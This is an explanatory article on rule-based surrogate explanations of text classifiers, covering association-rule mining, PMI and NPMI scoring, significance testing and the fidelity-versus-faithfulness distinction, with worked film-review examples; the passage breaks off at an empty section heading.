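# Rule-based surrogate explanations of text classifiers and their faithfulness

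## Text classifiers, surrogates and association rules

A rule-based surrogate explanation describes a text classifier through if-then rules about words, such as "if a review contains *dull*, the predicted class is negative". To obtain such rules, analysts run the classifier on a collection of documents, record the class it returns for each, count which words occur with which class, and keep the strongest associations. This requires no access to the classifier's parameters. The resulting rules are easy to read, but it is harder to tell whether they are true of the classifier.

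### The classifier as a black box

A text classifier is a function from a document to a class. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, write it as *f*: *X* → *C*, where *X* is the set of possible inputs and *C* is a finite list of classes. The list has two entries for a spam filter and several for a program that sorts questions by topic.

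A linear classifier, the simplest case, gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a document to choose a class. It is hard to read because it has so many weights. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, put the number at thousands to millions for text and behavioural data. They argue that reading only the heaviest weights helps little because each feature is present in so few cases. They cite a study that predicted personal traits from Facebook "likes", in which the page "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Users had liked on average 170 of 55,814 pages, so any one page was relevant to only a small fraction of the people whom the model classed as highly intelligent, and most words are similarly rare in documents.

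Neural networks are harder to interpret. They turn each token (a word or word piece) into a list of numbers, and successive layers mix these lists together, so the numbers that determine the predicted class depend on many tokens. A reader with all the parameters can trace the computation exactly and still not know which words mattered. Some networks have attention weights, which set how much each token contributes to the next layer. Researchers had treated these weights as an explanation built into the model, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, cite several studies that cast doubt on this interpretation.

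A black-box classifier is one that people query for its outputs without using its internal workings. Those workings may be unavailable because a company sells access only to the outputs. Sometimes people could inspect them but would learn little, which is why Ramon and colleagues count even a linear model as a black box once it uses many features.

### Surrogates

A surrogate is a simpler model that an analyst fits to the classifier's predictions, including the wrong ones. An ordinary classifier learns instead from the true labels, which are the classes that human annotators assign to the documents or, for reviews, the reviewers' own ratings.

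The code for a surrogate tree is almost the same as the code for an ordinary decision tree. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, describes building a surrogate by training a neural network on labelled data, collecting its predictions on the same data, and fitting a decision tree at most three levels deep to those predictions. An ordinary decision tree would be fitted to the original labels instead.

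The idea goes back to the mid-1990s, when Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a neural network. The paper reported each tree's accuracy, the share of test cases it classified correctly, and its fidelity, the share on which it gave the same class as the network. On heart-disease data, the tree reached 81.8% accuracy and 94.1% fidelity. On a set of DNA sequences, it reached 87.6% accuracy and 85.7% fidelity, so it gave the correct class slightly more often than it agreed with the network.

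The difference is clearest on examples the classifier gets wrong. *J-Miner* (2026) fits rules to the outputs of classifiers built on large language models, which are neural networks trained on a lot of text. One test used 281 two-class examples that the classifier got wrong and that were not used to fit the rules. A model that always predicted the correct label would agree with the classifier on none of them. Surface rules, whose conditions are words in the text, agreed with it on 50.9%, about the rate expected by chance. J-Miner's rules, which draw on the classifier's internal activity, agreed on 66.2%.

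A surrogate can also agree closely with a model and still perform poorly at the model's task. *Faithful to What?* (2025) examined regression, where the output is a number instead of a class. Its linear surrogates often tracked a network's outputs closely but predicted the true values less well than the network did, and in some cases less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. By contrast, Craven and Shavlik's earlier heart-disease tree was more accurate than one that a standard algorithm learned from the true labels (71.0%). Since neither figure can be inferred from the other, anyone reporting on a surrogate needs to specify whether a figure measures agreement with the model or accuracy on the task.

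### From three reviews to a rule

Surrogates take many forms. *Learning to Explain* (2025) uses typical sentences to explain a language model's classifications. Association rules are among the simplest surrogates, and three invented film reviews are enough to produce a rule.

| Review | Set of tokens | Classifier's prediction | Reviewer's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dull plot, dull acting." | {acting, dull, plot} | negative | negative |
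| "Clever plot, wonderful acting." | {acting, clever, plot, wonderful} | positive | positive |
| "Dull it is not." | {dull, is, it, not} | negative | positive |

The second column leaves out capitals, punctuation, repetitions and word order. What remains of each review is a set, and any set of tokens that occur together in a document, in whatever order, is an itemset. The itemset {acting, plot} occurs in two reviews, but the classifier returned a different class for each, so it is no guide to the prediction. The token *dull* also occurs in two reviews, and the classifier returned "negative" for both. That gives the rule

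{dull} → negative

An association rule is a statement that documents containing certain tokens (the antecedent) tend to receive a certain class (the consequent). Unlike an "if … then" statement in logic, it may no longer hold when another token is added to the antecedent.

This rule matches the classifier's prediction for both reviews it applies to, including the third, which the classifier got wrong. It matches the reviewer's verdict for only one of them, because the third reviewer liked the film, so it is a poor description of reviewers' opinions. Three reviews establish very little, though. The rule {not} → negative has no exceptions either, and the table doesn't show whether *dull* or *not* led to the third prediction.

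### From shopping baskets to classifiers

Association rules began with supermarket sales records. Bar codes had made it possible to store the items in each transaction, and *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* (Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami, 1993) proposed searching these records for rules. Its opening example is that 90% of transactions with bread and butter also include milk. The paper defines a rule's antecedent as a set of items and its consequent as a single item outside that set. The rule's confidence, 90% in this example, is the share of transactions containing the antecedent that also contain the consequent. A rule also needed enough support, which is the share of all transactions that contain both.

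The paper suggests several uses of association rules for a shop. It says that rules with bagels in the antecedent may help to determine which products would be affected if the shop stopped selling bagels. But counts of past baskets alone cannot show the effect of such an intervention. People who buy bagels and cream cheese together may stop buying the cheese when the bagels go, or they may keep buying it for toast. The same problem arises later with text classifiers, where a word can accompany a prediction without producing it.

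In *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* (1994), Agrawal and Srikant allowed several items in a rule's consequent and introduced Apriori, a much faster search that uses the fact that every subset of a frequent itemset is also frequent. They also warned against chaining rules, because *X* → *Z* may not have enough confidence even if *X* → *Y* and *Y* → *Z* do.

Liu, Hsu and Ma (1998) applied association rules to classification in *Integrating Classification and Association Rule Mining*. They kept only the rules whose consequent is a class label and built a classifier from them. It ranks the rules by confidence and breaks ties by support, here the share of cases that contain the antecedent and carry the class. The highest-ranked rule that fits a new case decides its class, and cases that no rule fits get a default class. The work was motivated partly by readability. Liu and colleagues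 mention a drug-screening project whose biologists wanted rules relating the colour of a sample to its final outcome. The standard system, which searched for a small set of rules, had found none of these, although they existed in the data.

These classifiers learned from true labels. To explain another model with the same method, an analyst replaces the true labels with that model's predictions. Moradi and Samwald do this for both text and tables. For text, they group the documents by the class the black box predicted and look for itemsets closely associated with each group.

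### One prediction or the whole classifier

A global explanation describes a classifier's behaviour over a whole set of documents. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why a particular review was classified as negative. The rule {dull} → negative can serve as either, but the evidence for it differs. For a global rule, the analyst counts over the full collection. For a local surrogate, the method in *ReasonX* is to generate a neighbourhood of random variants of the case, obtain the black box's class for each, and fit the simple model to those. For a review, the variants might be copies with some words removed.

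A local rule can hold near the case it explains but fail elsewhere. The word *disturbing*, for example, may go with the positive class in reviews of horror films and with the negative class in reviews of cartoons. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, reports that researchers usually measure a local surrogate's agreement with the black box only in the neighbourhood of the case being explained. Figures for local and global explanations are therefore not directly comparable. Local explanations can be combined into global ones. *CFIRE* (2025) collects the features that many local explanations mark as important, searches for sets that recur among them, and composes one compound rule per class.

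### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility are different qualities of a good explanation and are easy to confuse. Fidelity is how often the surrogate's output matches the classifier's on a stated set of documents. Faithfulness is the extent to which the explanation identifies what the classifier's prediction depends on. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful.

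The literature uses "fidelity" and "faithfulness" inconsistently. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) treats them as synonyms, while *Unifying VXAI* calls the comparison of a surrogate's outputs with the black box's "output faithfulness". A reader who sees a high "fidelity" score has to check what it measures.

Jacovi and Goldberg's main aim was to separate faithfulness from plausibility. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but does not reflect how the model reached its output. This may be the worst case, since the judge will act on the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations does not show that the explanations are faithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will soon learn to trust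 the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions will improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Word rules can mislead in the same way because they often look sensible, as when a rule links *dull* to a bad review.

Jacovi and Goldberg observe that treating fidelity as evidence of faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under that assumption, a surrogate with perfect fidelity would have to be faithful. They do not defend the assumption, and they cite work in which researchers trained models to mimic an original while yielding different explanations. More recently, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined when an openly available language model can stand in for a closed one, and found that agreement in predictions does not imply agreement about how much each part of the input contributed.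 If two language models can agree in one way and differ in the other, a short list of word rules can certainly match a classifier's predictions without reflecting how much each part of the input contributed to them.

A rule can predict an output without naming its cause. Suppose a light sensor controls a street's lamps, and in December the corner shop lowers its shutters at about the time it gets dark. A resident who doesn't know about the sensor notices that when the shutters are down, the lamps are on. This rule is right nearly every evening that winter. But if the shopkeeper leaves the shutters up one night, the lamps still come on, and if somebody covers the sensor at noon, they come on while the shop is open. In June the rule fails because the shutters come down in daylight, when the lamps are off.

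Rules about words can go wrong in the same way, so they need two separate tests. The first is whether the rules reproduce the classifier's outputs, including on documents not used to make the rules. The second is whether the classifier relies on the words that the rules name, so that its output changes when those words change and the rest of the document stays the same.

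## Measuring how strongly a token goes with a predicted class

Before analysts can test any rules, they have to choose some. A collection of reviews contains thousands of different tokens, and most of them have little to do with the class that the classifier returns. To find the ones that do, analysts give each pair of token and class a score. The usual scores are support, confidence, lift, PMI and NPMI, and all of them come from four counts:

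- *N*, the number of documents
- *n*(*t*), the number of documents that contain the token *t*
- *n*(*c*), the number of documents to which the classifier gives the class *c*
- *n*(*t*, *c*), the number of documents that contain *t* and receive *c*

A document counts once for a token, even if it repeats the token many times.

### Support, confidence and lift

Suppose a classifier labels 400 of 1,000 reviews negative and the other 600 positive. The word *refund* occurs in 50 of the reviews, and the classifier labels 45 of those 50 negative.

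Support is the share of documents in which a pattern occurs, but authors differ on whether the pattern includes the class. Without the class, the support of *refund* is *n*(*t*)/*N* = 50/1,000 = 0.05. With the class, it is *n*(*t*, *c*)/*N* = 45/1,000 = 0.045. Agrawal and colleagues included the consequent, which here is the class, in their 1993 definition. *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024), which scores phrases against a classifier's predictions with NPMI, leaves the class out. An analyst who sets a minimum support of 48 reviews would keep *refund* if support leaves out the class (50 reviews) but drop it if support includes the class (45).

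Confidence is the share of the documents containing the token that receive the class:

confidence(*t* → *c*) = *n*(*t*, *c*) / *n*(*t*) = 45/50 = 0.90

Two other quantities are easy to confuse with this measure. One is the reverse share, *n*(*t*, *c*)/*n*(*c*), the fraction of negative predictions that involve the word. For *refund*, it is only 45/400, or 0.11. The other is the probability that a classifier assigns to its own prediction for a single document, which people also call its confidence.

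A confidence figure means little without the class's base rate, *p*(*c*) = *n*(*c*)/*N*, which is the share of all documents that receive the class. The word *the* occurs in 950 of the reviews, and the classifier calls 565 of these positive. The rule {the} → positive therefore has a confidence of 0.59, which might look like a weak tendency. But the classifier calls 60% of all reviews positive, so a review with *the* in it is no more likely than any other to get that class. Lift corrects for this by dividing confidence by the base rate:

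lift(*t* → *c*) = confidence(*t* → *c*) / *p*(*c*)

For *refund* and the negative class, lift is 0.90/0.40 = 2.25, so the classifier labels reviews containing this word as negative 2.25 times as often as reviews overall. A lift of 1 means the token and the class are statistically independent, and a lift below 1 means they occur together less often than they would if they were independent.

### PMI is the logarithm of lift

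Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) proposed it as a measure of association between words and credited the formula to Robert Fano's 1961 work on information theory. Until then, psychologists had measured such associations by asking people. In one influential study, a few thousand subjects wrote down the word that came to mind after each of 200 others. Church and Hanks instead counted how often one word followed another within five words in millions of words of news text. Fano had called the measure "mutual information", a name that now refers to the average of PMI over all possible pairs of outcomes.

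For a token and a class, the definition is

PMI(*t*, *c*) = log₂ [ *p*(*t*, *c*) / ( *p*(*t*) · *p*(*c*) ) ]

where *p*(*t*, *c*) = *n*(*t*, *c*)/*N* and *p*(*t*) = *n*(*t*)/*N*. The fraction *p*(*t*, *c*)/*p*(*t*) is the same as *n*(*t*, *c*)/*n*(*t*), which is the confidence. Substituting it gives

PMI(*t*, *c*) = log₂ [ confidence(*t* → *c*) / *p*(*c*) ] = log₂ lift(*t* → *c*)

With base-2 logarithms, PMI is in bits, and each additional bit doubles the lift. For *refund*, PMI is log₂ 2.25 = 1.17 bits. A PMI of zero corresponds to a lift of 1.

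When an analyst ranks tokens for one class, *p*(*c*) is the same for every token. Dividing by a constant or taking a logarithm doesn't change the order, so confidence, lift and PMI all produce the same ranking. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) points out that ranking by PMI amounts to ranking by the class share alone in studies that searched datasets for suspicious words.

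The choice of measure matters when a list mixes classes. Suppose *delightful* occurs in 50 reviews and the classifier labels all of them positive. The token's confidence is 1.00, but its lift is 1/0.60 = 1.67, which ranks it below *refund* even though the rule for *refund* has five exceptions. A token's lift for class *c* cannot exceed 1/*p*(*c*), so sorting a combined list by lift or PMI favours the rarer class.

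### Why rare words come first

The next table adds two words to the example. *Abysmal* occurs in only two reviews, and the classifier labels both negative. All the scores are for the negative class.

| Token | Reviews containing it | Of these, called negative | Confidence | Lift | PMI (bits) | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *abysmal* | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.32 | 0.15 |
| *refund* | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 1.17 | 0.26 |
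| *the* | 950 | 385 | 0.405 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

*Abysmal* has the highest PMI, but this score is based on only two reviews. The rule for *refund* deserves more confidence, since it held in 45 of 50 reviews.

This is partly due to chance. A token that occurs in only one review has a confidence of either 0 or 1 for the negative class. The classifier labels 40% of reviews negative, so about 40% of these tokens will have a confidence of 1 even if none of them affects the classifier's predictions. Gardner and colleagues note that a strict ranking by PMI would return words that appear only once in the dataset.

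The rest follows from how lift is defined, and more data would not remove it. Lift cannot exceed 1/*p*(*c*) or 1/*p*(*t*), and for *the* the second limit is 1/0.95 = 1.05. Even if every review predicted negative contained *the*, PMI would be only 0.07 bits. The classifier does predict the negative class less often for reviews without *the* (15 out of 50, or 30%), but lift compares the reviews that contain the word with the whole collection, and these are almost the same set.

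Church and Hanks's results show the same tendency. In 15 million words of news text, *doctors* and *dentists* occurred together 8 times and scored 11.3 bits, whereas *doctors* and *nurses* occurred together 30 times and scored 10.7. Both associations are real, but the one with less evidence scored higher. *Dentists* was the rarer word, occurring 44 times compared with 241 for *nurses*.

Low scores are also unreliable. *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, a textbook appendix, notes that negative values mean little unless the collection is enormous, and that researchers commonly replace them with zero. The problem is worse for pairs of words than for a word and a class, because classes are common. Still, PMI would have been minus infinity if neither of the two reviews with *abysmal* had been classified as negative, which has a probability of about 0.36 when the word makes no difference.

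### NPMI

Gerlof Bouma proposed a normalised version of PMI in 2009, in a paper on finding collocations, which are words that habitually go together. It divides PMI by minus the logarithm of the joint probability:

NPMI(*t*, *c*) = PMI(*t*, *c*) / ( −log₂ *p*(*t*, *c*) )

The result lies between −1 and 1. It approaches −1 as the token and the class stop occurring together, is 0 when they are independent, and is 1 when neither occurs without the other.

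The divisor is larger for rarer combinations. For *refund*, *p*(*t*, *c*) is 0.045 and the divisor is 4.47, so NPMI is 1.17/4.47 = 0.26. For *abysmal*, *p*(*t*, *c*) is 0.002 and the divisor is 8.97, so NPMI is 0.15, and *abysmal* now ranks below *refund*.

NPMI is therefore higher when a token accounts for more of the class, as well as when it has fewer exceptions. A word would score 1 only if it occurred in all 400 reviews called negative and in none of the others. Suppose *money* occurs in 200 reviews, of which the classifier calls 160 negative. Its confidence is only 0.80 and its PMI is 1.00, but its NPMI is 0.38, well above that of *refund*. This makes NPMI more suitable for an analyst who wants a few rules that apply to many documents than for one who wants each rule to have as few exceptions as possible.

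NPMI also does not measure the strength of the evidence or correct for small counts, because it depends only on proportions. In a collection of 10,000 reviews with the same proportions, *abysmal* would occur in 20 reviews, and the classifier would call all of them negative. NPMI would still be 0.15, although 20 out of 20 would happen by chance only about once in 90 million times and two out of two happens about once in six.

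### Minimum support, smoothing and significance tests

The simplest remedy for small counts is to ignore rare tokens. Church and Hanks left out pairs that occurred together five times or fewer, and called this threshold simple but arbitrary. In the example, a minimum of five reviews removes *abysmal* and keeps *refund*. However, a minimum also removes any rare word that does influence the classifier, and it treats a word that occurs in six reviews the same as one that occurs in six hundred.

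Smoothing adds a constant to every count before shares are computed. With a constant of 1, the counts for *abysmal* change from 2 negative and 0 positive to 3 and 1, and its confidence falls from 1.00 to 0.75. The counts for *refund* become 46 and 6, so its confidence falls only from 0.90 to 0.88, and it now ranks first. The textbook appendix gives 0.1 to 3 as common values for the constant. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) used 100, on far larger datasets, to emphasise the most discriminative words. On 1,000 reviews, a constant of 100 would reduce the confidence of *refund* to 0.58. Adding the same constant to each class also pulls every share towards an even split, here 0.50, rather than the base rate of 0.40. An analyst can avoid this by adding constants in proportion to the class sizes, such as 0.8 to the negative count and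 1.2 to the positive one.

Neither remedy says how surprising a count is. A significance test does, by asking how often a result at least this extreme would occur if the token and the class were independent. The starting point is a table of four counts, shown here for *refund*:

| | Called negative | Called positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains *refund* | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Does not contain it | 355 | 595 | 950 |
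| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Under independence, 40% of the 50 reviews with *refund* would get the negative class, which makes 20 of them. The expected counts in the other cells are 30, 380 and 570. The chi-square statistic takes the difference between the observed and expected count in each cell, squares it, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

χ² = 25²/20 + 25²/30 + 25²/380 + 25²/570 = 54.8

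For a table of this size, a value above 3.84 has a probability of less than 0.05 under independence. A value of 54.8 or more has a probability of about one in eight trillion, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the association between *refund* and the predicted class.

The chi-square test relies on an approximation that fails when expected counts are small. Under independence, the expected number of negative predictions among the two reviews with *abysmal* is 0.8. The test gives a statistic of 3.0 and a probability of 0.08, which is too low. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by holding the row and column totals fixed and computing the probability of each possible table directly. If the word makes no difference, the first review is predicted negative with probability 400/1,000 and, if it is, the second with probability 399/999. The probability that both are predicted negative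 is therefore 0.16, which is not unusually low.

Some researchers have tried to combine strength and significance in one number. Church and Hanks suggested that a statistical test could replace their threshold. Damani (2013), in *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence*, built significance into the measure and reports that the new measure outperformed other co-occurrence measures on many word-association datasets.

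### Testing thousands of tokens at once

A probability of 0.05 is a reasonable threshold for one word chosen in advance. An analyst who tests 5,000 tokens at that threshold could get up to 250 significant results even if the classifier used none of them. Chance associations also affect rankings. Suppose 2,000 tokens occur in exactly two reviews each and have no connection with the predicted class. For about 320 of them, both reviews will happen to be ones the classifier labels negative. PMI would rank all 320 in a tie with *abysmal* for first place, ahead of *refund*.

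The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 5,000 tokens, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00001. *Refund* passes easily. A word that occurs only in reviews the classifier labels negative would have to occur in at least 13 of them to pass. The correction therefore also sets a minimum support, which depends on the base rate and the number of tokens tested.

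Gardner and colleagues use this correction with a test that treats the base rate as known. For a token that occurs *n* times, with an observed class share of *p̂* and an expected share of *p*₀, they compute

*z* = ( *p̂* − *p*₀ ) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n* )

The numerator is the strength of the association, and the denominator shrinks as the token becomes more frequent. For *refund*, *z* is 7.2. The expected share, *p*₀, has to fit the data. Gardner and colleagues could use one third because their dataset had three equally common labels, but a classifier's predictions rarely divide so evenly. Setting *p*₀ to one half for the 1,000 reviews would give *the* a *z* of 5.8. It would appear strongly associated with the positive class only because the classifier labels 60% of all reviews positive.

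Large collections create the opposite problem, because even tiny associations become significant. With two equally common classes and a required *z* of 5, roughly the Bonferroni threshold for 28,000 words, a word that occurs 100 times needs a class share of 0.75 to pass, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 0.525. In the review example, the chi-square statistic for *the* is 2.2, which is not significant. Ten times as many reviews with the same proportions would raise it to 22, with a p-value of about three in a million, but the lift would still be 1.01. A significance test can show that an association is unlikely to be an accident of the sample, but analysts also need a minimum lift or confidence to ensure that the association is strong enough to justify a rule.

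These tests also assume that observations are independent, but ten copies of the same complaint provide little more evidence than one. Counting each document once per token, as above, at least prevents a review that repeats *refund* from counting several times. Gardner and colleagues counted every appearance separately, which makes little difference for the short sentences they studied but could matter for long reviews.

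### Counting predictions or counting true labels

All these formulas also work with true labels, but the results then describe the dataset rather than the classifier. The two sets of results can differ considerably even when the classifier is accurate. Suppose that reviewers gave a negative rating in 400 of the 1,000 reviews, the same number that the classifier labelled negative, but in only 30 of the 50 reviews containing *refund*. The other 20 praised a shop for returning the money promptly.

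| Rule {refund} → negative | Counting predictions | Counting true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Lift | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| PMI (bits) | 1.17 | 0.58 |

To produce these figures, the classifier need only label 15 satisfied customers' reviews negative and miss 15 negative reviews elsewhere. It would still classify about 97% of the reviews correctly. Counting only true labels would show a moderate association, but not the much stronger one in the classifier's predictions. The difference between the columns is a reason to suspect that the classifier relies too much on *refund*, though some other feature of the satisfied customers' reviews could also have misled it.

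Predictions are also cheaper than true labels, because a classifier can label any document with one query and no one has to be paid to do it. An analyst who doubts the rule for *abysmal* can collect another 50 reviews containing the word and run the classifier on them. The analyst should use these reviews only to estimate that rule's confidence, because adding them to the collection would distort the share of reviews that contain the word and possibly the base rate of the class.

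Gururangan and colleagues computed the PMI between each word and each true label in the training data for natural language inference. In this task, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers had built the datasets by reading a sentence and writing three others, one for each label. Words such as *outdoors*, *instrument* and *animal* went with entailment, and negations such as *nobody* and *no* went with contradiction.

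These associations come from the way people wrote the sentences. Workers who needed a sentence that was certain to be true replaced *dog* with *animal*, and those who needed a false one added a negation. The instructions included an example that used both *animals* and *outdoors*. In SNLI, one of the two datasets, a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair chose the correct label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. No single word accounts for much of this accuracy, since each of the top five contradiction words occurred in between 0.1% and 3.2% of the contradiction sentences.

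None of this shows how any particular classifier uses the words. Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples into those the simple classifier got right (easy) and those it got wrong (hard), then ran three stronger models on both groups. The best model on SNLI was correct on 93.4% of the easy examples and 72.7% of the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on these patterns. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the hard examples may also be harder in other ways.

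Gardner and colleagues applied their *z*-test to the labels of the same dataset, with a significance threshold of 0.01 corrected for 28,000 words. The test flagged many more words than a PMI analysis would suggest. The words *for* and *to* scored highest for the neutral label, although they are very common and only weakly associated with it. Others have since used the test to check new datasets. *CKBP v2* (2023), a collection of plausible and implausible commonsense statements, tested 3,852 words, ignored any that occurred fewer than 20 times, and found 83 with a significant association.

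Gardner and colleagues also tested whether a word's association with the labels carries over to a model. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest, and gave a trained model each word alone as input. On SNLI, the model's average probability for the label was higher for the high-*z* words than for the low-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points with a second model. They point out that a one-word input is very unnatural, and that a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

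A high score for a token may come from a longer expression that contains it, whichever class an analyst counts. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset for the same inference task, reports *salah* as one of the words most associated with entailment. *Salah* means "wrong" on its own, but it often occurs in *salah satu* ("one of"), which may explain the association. Counting single tokens does not separate the two uses.

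## Mining rules from a classifier's predictions

Scores for single tokens miss anything that depends on a combination of words, such as *salah satu* in Indonesian or *not good* in English. Rule mining searches for these combinations. After the classifier labels a collection of documents, a search program generates candidate patterns, such as itemsets or ordered phrases, and scores them with a measure such as confidence or lift. The analyst drops patterns that score below a threshold, removes redundant rules, and decides which class to assign when rules that match the same document predict different classes.

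Generating candidate rules takes the most computation. A vocabulary of 5,000 tokens has about 12.5 million possible pairs and 21 billion possible triples, most of which occur in no document.

### Searching level by level with Apriori

Apriori, the search that Agrawal and Srikant introduced in 1994, avoids most of this work because an itemset is never more frequent than any smaller itemset it contains. Every review that contains *refund*, *money* and *back* also contains *refund* and *money*, so the three words cannot occur together in more reviews than those two do. If a pair falls below the minimum support, so does every larger itemset that includes it, and the program does not need to count them.

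Suppose the minimum is 20 reviews in the collection of 1,000. The search then runs as follows:

1. Count every token and keep those that occur in at least 20 reviews. Say that 300 of the 5,000 tokens remain.
2. Form pairs from these 300 tokens only. There are 44,850 such pairs, and one pass through the reviews is enough to count them. Keep the pairs that occur in at least 20 reviews.
3. Join pairs that share a token into triples. For example, {good, not} and {not, value} give {good, not, value}. Before counting this triple, check the third pair inside it, {good, value}. If that pair occurs in only 12 reviews, drop the triple.
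4. Continue with larger itemsets until a level produces none.

The program then computes the confidence of each surviving itemset for each class. The same search works if support includes the class, because any negative review that contains three words also contains any two of them.

Support pruning also reduces the multiple-testing problem. With the 300 tokens and their pairs, the Bonferroni correction has to allow for about 45,000 tests instead of 12.5 million. A pattern that occurs only in reviews the classifier labels negative then has to occur in at least 15 of them to pass. The analyst can use this smaller count only if the minimum support applies to all reviews regardless of predicted class, because otherwise the selection would depend on the predictions being tested.

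Apriori works badly on text that repeats long passages. If 20 reviews end with the same notice of 20 different words, every subset of those words reaches the minimum support, so Apriori finds more than a million itemsets. Analysts can limit the length of itemsets, or keep only the largest itemset from each group that occurs in exactly the same documents.

Support-based search is still used to explain black boxes. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (Ofek and Somech, 2025) uses a generalised form of it to describe groups that a clustering program forms. In this method, an itemset's frequency measures how much of a group the explanation covers. Adding conditions never increases coverage, so coverage suits support-based pruning.

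### Why confidence cannot prune

Analysts usually care more about confidence than support, so it would be convenient to prune by confidence directly. This fails because confidence can rise when an itemset grows. In the same 1,000 reviews, suppose *not* and *good* have these counts:

| Itemset | Reviews containing it | Of these, called negative | Confidence for negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| {not} | 300 | 150 | 0.50 |
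| {good} | 250 | 75 | 0.30 |
| {good, not} | 40 | 36 | 0.90 |

A pair can't appear in more reviews than either of its words, and "not good" appears in only 40, compared with 300 and 250 for the individual words. But its confidence is higher, at 0.90. At a confidence threshold of 0.7, only the pair qualifies, so a program that forms pairs only from qualifying words would miss it. Apriori with a minimum of 20 reviews keeps both words and the pair, then finds the pair's high confidence.

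A word's confidence is an average over all the reviews that contain it, so a word with low confidence can still be part of a pattern with high confidence in a small group of those reviews. *Good* occurs with *not* in 40 reviews, of which the classifier labels 90% negative, and without *not* in 210, of which it labels 19% negative. The confidence of *good* for the negative class is therefore only 0.30. Lift and PMI have the same problem because they rank patterns for one class in the same order as confidence does.

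A minimum support threshold excludes rare patterns. An analyst who wants those too has to lower the threshold and count many more candidates, or restrict the search in some other way.

### Itemsets and ordered sequences

The itemset {good, not} matches reviews containing "not good", but also reviews containing "good and not expensive". Suppose the phrase "not good" occurs in 30 of the 40 reviews, and the classifier labels all 30 negative, along with 6 of the other 10. A rule about the phrase then has a confidence of 1.00, while the rule about the itemset has a confidence of 0.90 because it covers all 40 reviews.

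Frequent sequence mining finds tokens that occur in a particular order, either next to each other or with gaps between them. Support can still prune the search, because every text that contains "is not a" also contains "is not". But there are more candidates, since three different tokens form one itemset and six sequences. Each sequence also tends to have lower support than the itemset, which makes the estimate of its confidence less certain.

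In *Finding Shortcuts to a black-box model using Frequent Sequence Mining*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Smit (2023) applied this approach to fact-checking. The data came from FEVER, a collection of claims with Wikipedia passages that support or refute them. The thesis used a version with 98,000 training claims, 73% of them supported. The classifier was ExPred, a neural network trained on these claims.

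Smit split the claims into supported and refuted, mined each group, and removed every pattern found in both. Because the classes differ in size, Smit set the minimum support at 0.1% for refuted claims and about 0.3% for supported ones. The strongest patterns included "is not a", "has yet to" and "was unable to" for refuted claims, and "There is a" for supported ones. The thesis lists ten rules that had no exceptions in the labelled data. On claims containing these phrases, ExPred predicted the rule's class between 85% and 100% of the time.

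However, the split used the true labels, so the search found patterns in the dataset, and ExPred's predictions were used only to check them. Such a search can miss a phrase that is strongly associated with the model's predictions but only moderately with the labels, like *refund* in the earlier example. Agreement with the ten rules is also hard to interpret, because if nearly all claims with "is not a" are false, a model that properly checked each claim against the evidence would also refute nearly all of them.

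Smit also replaced each phrase with another, often one of opposite meaning, and recorded how often the attack succeeded. Replacing "has yet to" with "has acted" succeeded 90% of the time, and replacing "is exclusively" with "is" succeeded 60% of the time. Such a swap often changes whether the claim is true. A model that uses the evidence correctly should then change its answer, so a changed prediction does not show that the model relied on the phrase.

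The rules also apply to few claims. The most frequent single words in the refuted set, *refused* and *yet*, each occur in less than 0.4% of the data, although Smit describes the rules' support as high. Smit tested one dataset and one model, and acknowledges that the results may not carry over to others.

### Confident Itemsets Explanation

Moradi and Samwald designed Confident Itemsets Explanation (CIE) to avoid a minimum support threshold. They argue that frequent words seldom distinguish one class from another, and that a method limited to frequent itemsets misses rarer words that do. For each predicted class, CIE keeps the single tokens whose confidence reaches a threshold, then the pairs, the triples, and so on. It stops at a chosen length or when no itemset of the current length reaches the confidence threshold.

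An itemset's confidence must reach the threshold, and so must the confidence of every subset. The subset condition allows a level-by-level search without minimum support, but it also excludes {good, not} in the example above. The classifier labels 175 of the 250 reviews that contain *good* as positive, so {good} → positive just reaches a threshold of 0.7. If no other itemset applies, CIE will assign "positive" to a review that contains both *good* and *not*, although the classifier labels 90% of these reviews negative.

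Without a minimum support, every word that occurs in only one document also qualifies, for whatever class that document received.

#### The printed formula

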